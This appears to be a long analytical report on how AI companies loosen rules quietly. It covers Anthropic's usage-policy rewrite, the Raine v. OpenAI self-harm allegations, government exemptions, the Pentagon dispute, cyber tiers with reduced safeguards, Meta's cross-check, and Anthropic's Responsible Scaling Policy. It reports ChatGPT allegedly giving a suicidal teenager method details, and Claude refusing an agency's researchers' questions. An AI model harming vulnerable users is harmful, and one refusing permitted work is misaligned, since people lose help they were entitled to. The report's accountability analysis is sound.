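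In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk reviewed the policy for business readers and observed that most headlines had focused on this rule. The article's own title also comes from the rule, but the firm warns readers not to stop there. Engadget mentioned cruelty in its headline and the removal of the targeting ban in the last sentence of its article. Its subheading described Anthropic as "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". This was true of some election rules but wrong about targeting, and the new policy did not take effect until nine days after the midterms on 3 November.

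Nothing suggests that Anthropic added the cruelty rule as a distraction. Anyone who read to the end could see that the ban had been removed, and several outlets reported it accurately. But when an announcement mixes a dozen stricter rules with one looser one, news coverage will usually focus on the stricter rules. Anthropic could easily have prevented this by separately listing everything the policy newly allows.

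Anthropic's announcement left out at least one change. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, written for online marketers, compared the old and new texts and found that automated publishing was no longer on the list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure. The old policy had listed "media or professional journalistic content" if a customer used Claude to generate and publish it automatically. Anthropic described the section as rewritten for clarity, with unchanged requirements for high-risk recommendations.

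This loss may be smaller than it sounds. The old duty of review applied to advice, recommendations and decisions that directly affect individuals, which an automated sports report rarely contains. The new policy also bans networks of fake news sites more explicitly than before. Still, a publisher that had to consider these duties in October no longer does, and it would not have learned this from the company's summary.

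Search Engine Journal also noticed that the policy no longer forbids presenting Claude's output as "human-generated". The policy still forbids making people believe they are chatting with a human.

The election section also lost its ban on "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", which appeared in the September 2025 text and has no equivalent in the new one. Engadget and Marks & Clerk both reported the end of the targeting ban, but neither mentioned this deletion. The phrase was so vague that removing it may not matter, but its absence from both reports shows how easily a small deletion can go unnoticed in a large rewrite.

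### The self-harm rules in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. On 22 October they amended their complaint to allege that the company had twice weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm before his death.

The rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec and an earlier set of guidelines. The quotations below appear in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the lawyers' press summary, *News Alert* (2025), and TIME.

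| Version | What ChatGPT should do when a user talks about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" |
| 8 May 2024 | "Provide a space for users to feel heard and understood"; not "change or quit the conversation"; not "encourage or enable self-harm" |
| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations"; "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" |

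The Raines allege that the first change replaced a clear rule requiring refusal with contradictory instructions, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. They say the second removed suicide and self-harm from "disallowed content", and that OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged. Their lawyer Jay Edelson told TIME that it was an "intentional decision".

The quotations are selective. OpenAI's May 2024 text also instructed the model to encourage the user to seek support and to provide crisis resources. The February 2025 text still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, under the heading about risky situations, but *News Alert* describes that ban as downgraded to an instruction to take care. Read alone, the plaintiffs' summary makes the February edit seem looser than it was.

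The move from refusal to conversation did give the model more latitude, but it did not necessarily make users less safe. A teenager who confides in a chatbot and gets "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else, so there is a decent case for a model that stays in the conversation and points to help. However, a model that must keep talking about suicide has many more chances to say something terrible than one that flatly refuses, and the plaintiffs have a point that the May 2024 text requires a difficult balance.

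The published versions of the rules can't show why OpenAI changed them. The edits are consistent with a wish to keep people talking, but also with advice from clinicians who dislike abrupt refusals. Internal messages might settle the question, as they partly did for Meta.

The texts also do not establish that the February edit changed what ChatGPT told Adam. The plaintiffs point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, while the share of messages containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. But these figures cover one person whose condition was getting worse, and there is no comparison with what would have happened under the old text. The complaint also says that ChatGPT was giving him technical information about suicide methods by January. If so, the model was already breaking the May 2024 rule against enabling self-harm before the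 edit.

The complaint calls the February edit a "reprogramming", which implies that ChatGPT followed the new text from the day OpenAI published it. But the Model Spec works mostly through training, so the edit may have affected answers weeks later, or it may have only described behavior OpenAI had already trained into the model. A court would need OpenAI's training records to establish a link between the edit and ChatGPT's answers.

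### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI first responded in a blog post on the day of the original lawsuit. Fortune reported that the company said it had made significant progress in reducing flattery and emotional reliance in GPT-5, compared with the older GPT-4o, and promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards can "degrade" over many exchanges.

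In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Fortune's account of the original complaint, OpenAI's systems found 377 messages with self-harm content, and the chatbot often didn't offer crisis resources. These claims can both be true, because a hundred referrals over several months could still leave many conversations without one.

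A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In its filings in those proceedings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" instead of a product. If the courts accept this, strict product liability claims, including two of the Raines' seven, could fail regardless of how the Model Spec changed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that families were still fighting such cases in San Francisco, so the accusations about the Model Spec are best read as allegations.

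Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) confirms that the family filed the amended complaint on 22 October 2025, 532 days after the May 2024 version of OpenAI's rules and 252 days after the February 2025 version. The original complaint, filed in August, focused on a rushed launch and inadequate testing. Although the family had strong reason to look for evidence against OpenAI, it did not allege that the company had relaxed its self-harm safeguards until the amended complaint two months later.

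OpenAI had not hidden the texts, and the press summary links to all of them on the company's own websites. But the Model Spec published in May 2024 was the first, so there was no earlier version to compare it with. The previous rules were in a separate file with a different name, so software that watches a web page for changes would not have detected the difference. Someone had to remember the old guidelines and connect them with the new document. The Raines' lawyers therefore had to work out which documents to compare, whereas The Intercept already knew which three words to look for.

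The Raines' lawyers could download dated versions of OpenAI's rules and use them to argue about intent in the lawsuit, whereas New Mexico needed court-ordered disclosure to get Meta's internal messages. This difference gives companies an unfortunate incentive to publish less. OpenAI faces awkward questions about its edits partly because it published the Model Spec and kept the old versions available.

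### How outsiders compare versions

Comparing two versions of a policy requires reliable, dated copies of both, which some companies supply themselves. Anthropic's archive has policies from as far back as September 2023, each with its effective date and a link to the previous version. OpenAI includes the date of each Model Spec in its web address.

Companies control their own archives of past policies. Anthropic's archived 2024 policy, for example, is on a live web page with a 2026 copyright notice and a menu of products that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the policy. There is no sign that Anthropic has altered the policy text, but a reader couldn't rule that out from this page alone.

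The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, provides an independent way to check for policy edits through its Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Its software visits pages at irregular intervals. If it saved a policy on the 3rd and again on the 20th, a researcher would know only that the edit happened between those dates, and would miss a version that was online for a week in between. Anyone can avoid this by asking the Wayback Machine to save the page on the day of an announcement.

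The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' policies and publishes what it finds, so people without time to check can still follow them. Commercial services monitor more platforms with less human work. ConductAtlas checks 343 platforms, many of them daily, and stores each captured document with a hash to protect against tampering. It has five versions of Anthropic's policy, including one from 21 October 2026, three weeks before that text took effect.

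The site's copies are more useful than its summaries. An AI model writes the summaries, and the site warns that no person has read them. The summary of Anthropic's rewrite lists the new structure, weapons provisions and a program for security researchers, but omits the most important loosening of the rules, the end of the ban on voter targeting. A customer who relied on these alerts would have learned that the policy had changed but not that this ban had ended. The summary also describes throttling (slowing down a customer's access) as a new penalty, although it quotes the old policy as already allowing it.

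Once someone has both versions of a policy, ordinary software can mark every difference within seconds. This works well for small wording changes but badly for rewrites like OpenAI's in January 2024 or Anthropic's in October 2026, because the software shows a moved rule as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Anthropic gathered rules about fake accounts and fake news sites from four parts of its old policy into one new section. A comparison of the old and new versions would mark most of the text as changed.

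A slower but better method is to list every prohibition in the old policy and look for its successor anywhere in the new one. A rule with no successor, or with one that covers less, is a possible loosening. Any of these missing from the company's announcement may be a silent change. For a policy as long as Anthropic's, this takes perhaps an afternoon. It still needs judgment, because a deleted rule is sometimes covered by a broader one.

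### Vaguer rules and unchanged practice

Even a perfect comparison of two versions of a policy can't show whether enforcement changed. A company can enforce a vague rule strictly or ignore a precise one, and OpenAI may not have enforced its ban on military use. Before deleting the ban in January 2024, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce it. Custom chatbots on its platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. If OpenAI had tolerated such use all along, the deletion changed little besides the text, but if it had been turning down military customers, the deletion opened a large market.

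The opposite problem arises when a company rewords a rule and says that nothing has changed. In June 2024, Anthropic banned all official law enforcement uses of Claude except back-office tasks and the analysis of data to find missing persons. It replaced this language in August 2025 and stated that the update did not change what was allowed. The current policy bans particular practices, such as predictive policing, and allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" that doesn't serve a banned purpose. On a literal reading, a police department could not have used Claude to look for trends in anonymized crime figures under the 2024 policy but can do so now. However, Anthropic may have counted such work as back-office analysis from the start, in which case its statement was correct.

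Vague wording also lets a company change its practice without visibly changing its policy. As long as the policy banned "military and warfare", OpenAI had to edit a public page before it could openly take on such work. With a ban on harming others, it can decide, without changing the text, that planning supply convoys is harmless one year and that someone else is responsible for choosing targets the next. The best argument for precise prohibitions is that a company can't relax them without leaving a trace, even though they are clumsy and sometimes block good uses.

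For now, most evidence about enforcement comes from the companies. Anthropic examined 250,000 US conversations from the last full week of September 2026 and found that about 0.002% of them, or around five, included requests that violated its election rules, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026). This suggests that ordinary users rarely break these rules, but the analysis covers Claude.ai, the consumer app, and a political consultancy that produces messages for a million voters would more likely connect its own software to the model.

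The September sample dates from before the new policy took effect, so the voter-targeting ban still applied. If Anthropic repeats the exercise, the figure could be lower only because targeting no longer counts as a violation. To make the two figures comparable, Anthropic would have to count the later conversations under the old rules as well. It would be even more useful if Anthropic published how many accounts it warned or suspended under each rule before and after the edit, because outsiders could then see whether it had been enforcing the ban before removing it.

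## Exemptions and reclassified customers

When a company exempts a customer from a rule, it leaves the published policy unchanged, so comparing old and new versions won't reveal the exemption. For example, an AI developer might ban intelligence work in its public policy but permit it in a private contract with one agency. Each further contract of this kind narrows the rule's coverage, and readers of the policy can't tell by how much.

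An exemption is also less likely to meet opposition than a rule loosened for everyone, which some customers may object to. The exempted customer asked for the change and has good reason to keep quiet about it. The people it could harm, such as the targets of an intelligence agency, usually have no dealings with the AI company. Outside testers are unlikely to notice the exemption because it doesn't apply to their accounts.

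Exemptions can still be the safer choice. A rule that suits most customers will be a bad fit for a few, and a company that refuses to exempt them may end up loosening the rule for everyone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its ban on voter targeting.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's usage policy allows the company's contracts with some government customers to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The restrictions in the contract and the applicable safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. This clause does not require the company to consult anyone outside or to announce the contract.

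Anthropic announced the first such exceptions in 2024, when it made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons still applied.

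The company later published its criteria. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, lists five factors that it considers before it adapts the rules for an agency:

- how suitable the models are for the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to stay in dialogue with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under, including legal limits and public commitments

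These factors are sensible, and the last is the most valuable because a court or a parliamentary committee may catch abuses that an AI company never sees. But Anthropic sets no minimum for any of them, so an agency with weak oversight might still qualify because it has thorough lawyers and responsive staff. Anthropic also doesn't publish a list of the agencies that have received exceptions, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strictly it applies the factors.

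The help page also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain barred, while the 2024 announcement did not. This is probably a clarification, since the announcement kept all other restrictions in place.

Both documents limit the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a lower tier in Anthropic's risk scheme. The limit would be an important safeguard because it would keep customers with special terms from using the company's more dangerous models. However, Anthropic introduced it with the words "at present", and it is unclear whether it still applies. The help page included the limit in March 2026, but the clause in the current usage policy, which took effect eight months later, mentions no safety level. The policy might grant a general power that the help page narrows, or Anthropic might have dropped the limit and left an old page online.

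### The dispute with the Pentagon

Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* gives a better reason to doubt that the help page covers all of Anthropic's government work. It describes a usage policy addendum for military and intelligence use, with carve-outs for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, Anthropic agreed to drop every usage restriction except the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

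That offer went much further than the help page. Weeks after the talks collapsed, the page still said that the ban on designing or using weapons applied to government customers, with no exception for the armed forces. The offer wasn't a signed contract, and Anthropic may have written the page with ordinary agencies in mind. But a reader who relied on the page would have believed that Anthropic kept its weapons ban for every government, when it had been willing to drop most of it for one.

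The Pentagon rejected both remaining limits and demanded the right to "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* sets out the two positions. Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform.

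The Pentagon has a point, because its leaders answer to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic's answer mainly to its directors and investors. Generals also don't want to find out during an operation that a supplier disapproves. However, the Pentagon was free to buy a different product. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes Judge Rita Lin as saying that if the department had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

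"All lawful uses" is also about the least visible form a permission can take. If a contract names forbidden uses, somebody has to amend it to allow one of them, but if it allows whatever is legal, the customer's own lawyers can widen the permission by reading a surveillance law more permissively, possibly in a classified memo. The AI company might not learn of the change, and comparing versions of the contract wouldn't reveal it.

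The negotiation over a $200 million contract failed. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or to designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation. The Pentagon then sent Anthropic two letters invoking two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

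Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim." According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and had kept working closely with the company while portraying it as a threat.

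The other court, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, upholding the second designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: Claude had turned down questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had complained that a possible operation would breach its terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the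 government opposed the request on 18 November.

The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the contract allowed. Lin had found no legitimate basis for thinking that Anthropic would become a saboteur. Either way, the Pentagon shared a concern with critics of authorized weakening, although it worried about added restrictions rather than removed ones. It depended on a system whose safeguards someone else could change, and it feared that it would not find out in time. A record of every change to the military version of Claude, open to both parties, would have met part of that concern without letting the Pentagon do as it liked with Claude.

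The public learned the outline of these terms largely because the parties fell out. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* notes that Anthropic had applied the same restrictions to Claude Gov, its version for government, since the military began using it in March 2025, and that the department praised the company throughout. If Anthropic had given way in February 2026, it could have signed away the two limits without changing its public usage policy.

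Other AI companies may now prefer to give in to the Pentagon's demands. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing such demands. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the incentive to give in is real. A company that quietly grants the exemption will probably never have to explain it, while one that refuses may lose its military business and spend most of a year in court.

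### Looser tiers for security work

The AI companies negotiate exemptions for governments individually. They have also set up standing programs, mostly for cybersecurity, that thousands of customers could join to get looser safeguards.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the public version's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The next versions followed on 1 September. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), they again shared one model, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organizations with approved work in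 cybersecurity or the life sciences.

Five weeks later Anthropic opened Mythos to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that the company introduced on 6 October. All include Mythos 5.1, with safeguards that depend on the tier. Penetration testing and red teaming, which appear in the table, both mean attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

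| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

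Anthropic decides on every application and reviews those for Specialized Access with the US government. Individuals need a government photo ID and a description of their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. The applicant only has to attest that it meets several other conditions, including background checks on staff.

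In June, Mythos was available only to a small group that Anthropic had chosen in collaboration with the US government. By October, a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply and expect an answer within two days. Approved researchers get Mythos with Defense Access safeguards, which are stricter than those for red teams, so users can no longer tell from the model's name how strict its filters are.

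OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of its equivalent program, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model that OpenAI trained further to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with its own set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model's training still led it to refuse. The test covers only the most sensitive kind of work, and Blue may well make a larger difference to routine malware analysis, which the filters were more likely to block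 by mistake.

OpenAI reviews each application itself, weighing the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is vague enough to justify almost any choice. A purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. Individuals can apply only for Blue, but OpenAI says "some individuals may have access as an exception" to Red. It does not say how many exceptions it allows or what criteria it uses to choose them.

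### Why the companies loosen safeguards for some customers

Both companies argue that strict filters hurt the people who protect computer systems. Security analysts have to study malware and test whether flaws are exploitable, so their requests to a model look much like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI adds that attackers will soon use AI at much greater speed and scale, so defenders have little time to prepare.

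There is some evidence that the looser models help. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Google fixed it. A customer quoted in OpenAI's announcement said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts. The customer's statement is a testimonial in OpenAI's own launch material, but anyone can look up the Chrome flaw by its public identifier.

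The same results show why the tiers need guarding, since a model that finds a flaw in Chrome for a defender can also find one for a criminal who has stolen the defender's login. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its developers did not intend. OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal promises to limit the extra risk.

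### A field in an account record

Moving a customer into one of these tiers requires no new model or change to any public text. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic emailed one applicant to approve them for the Cyber Verification Program, which then had a single level of access. The recipient published the email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic's Safeguards Team wrote that it had "adjusted the safeguards" on one account, identified by its organization number, and that basic penetration testing and similar work would "no longer be blocked by default". The approval covered only the uses in the application and had no stated expiry date, but Anthropic could narrow or revoke it.

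The safeguards had in effect changed because a person or a piece of software attached a permission to that number. Nobody logged in to another organization's account, including the customer's colleagues, would have noticed a change. The public knows about this approval only because the customer posted it.

Under the October rules, a customer's administrator on Anthropic's developer platform chooses which employees get the looser safeguards by putting them into a workspace and turning on a switch. The administrator can add people later without a new application, up to the tier's limit. On a Team plan, the administrator cannot choose, and approval loosens the safeguards for every user in the organization, including any who never do security work. OpenAI leaves its looser setting off by default, so an approved user must also turn it on for a request in its coding app.

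All the checks take place before anyone changes the account. Once the permission is set, the model treats an account that went through a two-week review the same as one that an employee upgraded as a favour. Both companies presumably restrict who can set the permission and log each change, but neither has described those controls in its program documents.

A company can also change what a tier allows without moving any accounts between tiers. An earlier copy of OpenAI's help page on Daybreak stated that its Astra model kept standard safeguards for Blue users. In a later copy, Blue users get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra if their organization also has approval for Red. OpenAI had disclosed in the earlier copy that it was working on extending access to Blue customers. But the page shows only when OpenAI last updated it, so a reader without the older copy could not see what had changed.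 The newest models remain stricter, since GPT-6.2 Astra keeps standard safeguards for everyone without Red.

Anthropic's program may have changed in a similar way. In the September email, the company said that, whatever a customer's status, it would block mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to control hacked computers. The October page gives examples of activities prohibited in every tier, and neither is among them. Both may still be prohibited, because the list is not exhaustive and the usage policy still applies. Alternatively, Anthropic may now allow them for red teams, who often need to imitate an attacker's methods.

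### Facebook's cross-check program

Facebook exempted users on a far larger scale long before any of these programs existed. Its cross-check program shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent users of Facebook and Instagram from automated content moderation. Meta, which owns both platforms, described the program as a second layer of review to avoid removing posts by mistake. Automated filters make errors, and wrongly removing a post by a head of state or a newspaper does more damage than most. AI companies make a similar argument about refusals.

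Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the program covered millions of accounts and enabled billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down. A post can reach most of its audience while it waits for a second review. For example, Scroll.in's *Meta Oversight Board recommends overhaul of 'cross-check' programme* reports that Facebook did not immediately delete a famous footballer's posts that broke its rule against sharing intimate images without consent.

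Facebook staff understood the problem by 2019. *Facebook moderation scandal xcheck cross check* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2022), a copy of an article from The Verge, quotes a confidential internal review that found favouritism to be widespread and "not publicly defensible". The reviewers wrote that "we are not actually doing what we say we do publicly" and called this "a breach of trust". The company had marked the review as privileged legal material, and the public did not learn of it for about two years.

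The review became public in September 2021, when Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who later obtained Meta's chatbot standards, described it in the Wall Street Journal. The wider disclosures came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Within days the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to check its content decisions, said it would look into the program. Meta formally asked for the board's advice about a week later.

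The Board should not have had to learn the details of cross-check from a newspaper. The program had been a central issue when the Board considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, and the Board accused Meta of not having been "fully forthcoming" about it. An overseer that depends on a company's answers can be misled by an incomplete one, and exemptions are easy to leave out because no public document mentions them.

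One of Meta's questions to the Board was what criteria it should use to decide whom to include, although the list already covered millions of accounts. This suggests that Meta had added accounts faster than it had developed principles for managing the list. That is a natural result when adding an account avoids an embarrassing mistake today and nobody has a reason to remove one.

The Oversight Board published its opinion on 6 December 2022, with 32 recommendations. It told Meta to measure and audit the program, publish key figures about it, and remove or hide seriously harmful posts during the second review. Removing or hiding these posts would have kept the protection against mistakes while taking away most of the benefit of breaking the rules.

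Meta does not have to follow the Board's advice. It responded to the recommendations and promised, in an update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), that its changes would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". Meta (2023) then reported its progress in quarterly updates. Meta says that in April 2024 it renamed the part of the program that gives listed users a second review, from Early Response Secondary Review to Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. That part was therefore still running more than a year after the opinion, but someone searching for the old name would miss it. These are Meta's accounts of its own work, and they don't establish how much the treatment of prominent users has changed.

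AI exemptions would be harder to expose than Facebook's cross-check program was. Any user could see that a celebrity's post was still up and compare it with their own deleted one. The answers a model gives an exempt customer are private, so other users can't compare them with the answers they get.

### Controls on exemptions

An expiry date is the easiest remedy. Exemptions stay in place after the reasons for them end, because a test finishes or a trusted employee leaves and nobody remembers the account. Anthropic requires customers in its cyber program to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days, but the approval it sent in September had no end date. Companies can also make customers qualify again, as OpenAI did when it required individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys by 1 October 2026 or lose their access.

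When exemptions expire, a hospital's security team could lose access in the middle of an attack. A warning a few weeks ahead and a short grace period would mostly solve this. A worse danger is that renewals become automatic. Whoever renews an exemption should first check how the customer has used it, which the monitoring in both programs ought to make possible.

Each exemption also needs a named person who approved it. The September email was signed by a team and had a reference number, which Anthropic may be able to trace to a person in its files. Anthropic requires a firm that wants to use the looser model in services for its own clients to give the name and title of the officer who signs off, and it could apply that stricter standard to itself. It need not publish the name, since that might expose an employee to pressure, but the approver should not be the person trying to close the sale.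 For a contract as large as the Pentagon's, the board should probably decide.

If companies published counts of exceptions, outsiders could see whether they are still rare. A company could report twice a year how many organizations hold each tier and how many people that includes, because one approval on a Team plan may cover a whole firm. It could also report how many applications it refused and how many approvals it revoked. If Facebook had published such figures for its cross-check program, outsiders would have questioned the list's growth into the millions well before 2021.

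Companies should break the counts down by which rule they waived and for what kind of customer. A total alone would mislead, since one military contract may matter more than a thousand security researchers. Companies could report a range, such as "one to five agencies", if governments object that even a small number reveals something about their intelligence work. A range reveals very little, and it would still be more than Anthropic now publishes. Each report should also list changes to the tiers themselves, because a company could otherwise loosen the safeguards for every member of a tier without changing the count.

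An outside auditor should hold the full list of names. If it were published, criminals could use it to find the accounts most worth stealing. The auditor should take the list directly from the system that applies the safeguards and match every account on it to an application, an approver and an expiry date. If an account has looser settings but no paperwork, the company should find out whether the cause was a clerical error or a favour.

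That check would not catch every government exception. When a contract waives a rule that no filter enforces, no setting changes and the exception appears only in the contract. The auditor therefore also has to read the contracts, which for intelligence agencies means employing people with security clearances. Because the Oversight Board received incomplete answers about cross-check, the auditor should have the right to say publicly that a company has withheld records, even when it can't disclose what is in them.

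## Revisions of frontier safety frameworks

A revised safety framework changes what a company requires of itself before it trains or releases any model, unlike an exemption, which loosens the rules for one customer. The frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare versions, which they can't do with private contracts. But the documents are long, companies sometimes rewrite them entirely, and most readers probably learn what changed from the company's own summary.

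### Who may amend a framework

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2024 version required the same approvals, as quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, so Anthropic did not relax this rule to get the 2026 rewrite through. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the rule.

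This formally separates duties, because the people who propose a change are not the body that approves it. But the officer also approves model releases, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of noncompliance. An officer who finds a rule inconvenient in one of these roles can propose changing it. The arrangement is reasonable, since the officer may also know best which rules don't work, but the board will depend heavily on the officer's account of what an amendment does.

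Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power over amendments to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy than over some decisions made under it. The trust must approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on marginal risk, but the board could delete that requirement after only consulting the trust. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. It did not give the trust a vote on amendments, although the trust elects some of the directors who vote on them.

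Anthropic must publish each new version of its frontier safety framework on or before the day it takes effect, so it can revise the framework without advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and that version took effect the same day. Outsiders had no time to object to the rewritten framework before it applied, whereas customers had 35 days to read the rewritten usage policy before it bound them.

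The 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document. According to OpenAI, the team recommends changes to a Safety Advisory Group, to which it reports. OpenAI (2025) described the advisory group in February as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. In May 2026, the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own section on updates and approvals, so anyone following OpenAI's commitments now has to track both documents. The new document explains how OpenAI's practices meet new laws, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

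### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

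Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list alone. An appendix describes three situations in which it will still respond to what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
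- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay as needed.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a serious effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here roughly means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. None of the three situations covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has not committed to delaying in what may be the most dangerous case. Version 3.1 added that the company may consider pausing in other circumstances, but it was already free to do so.

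Anthropic mainly argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

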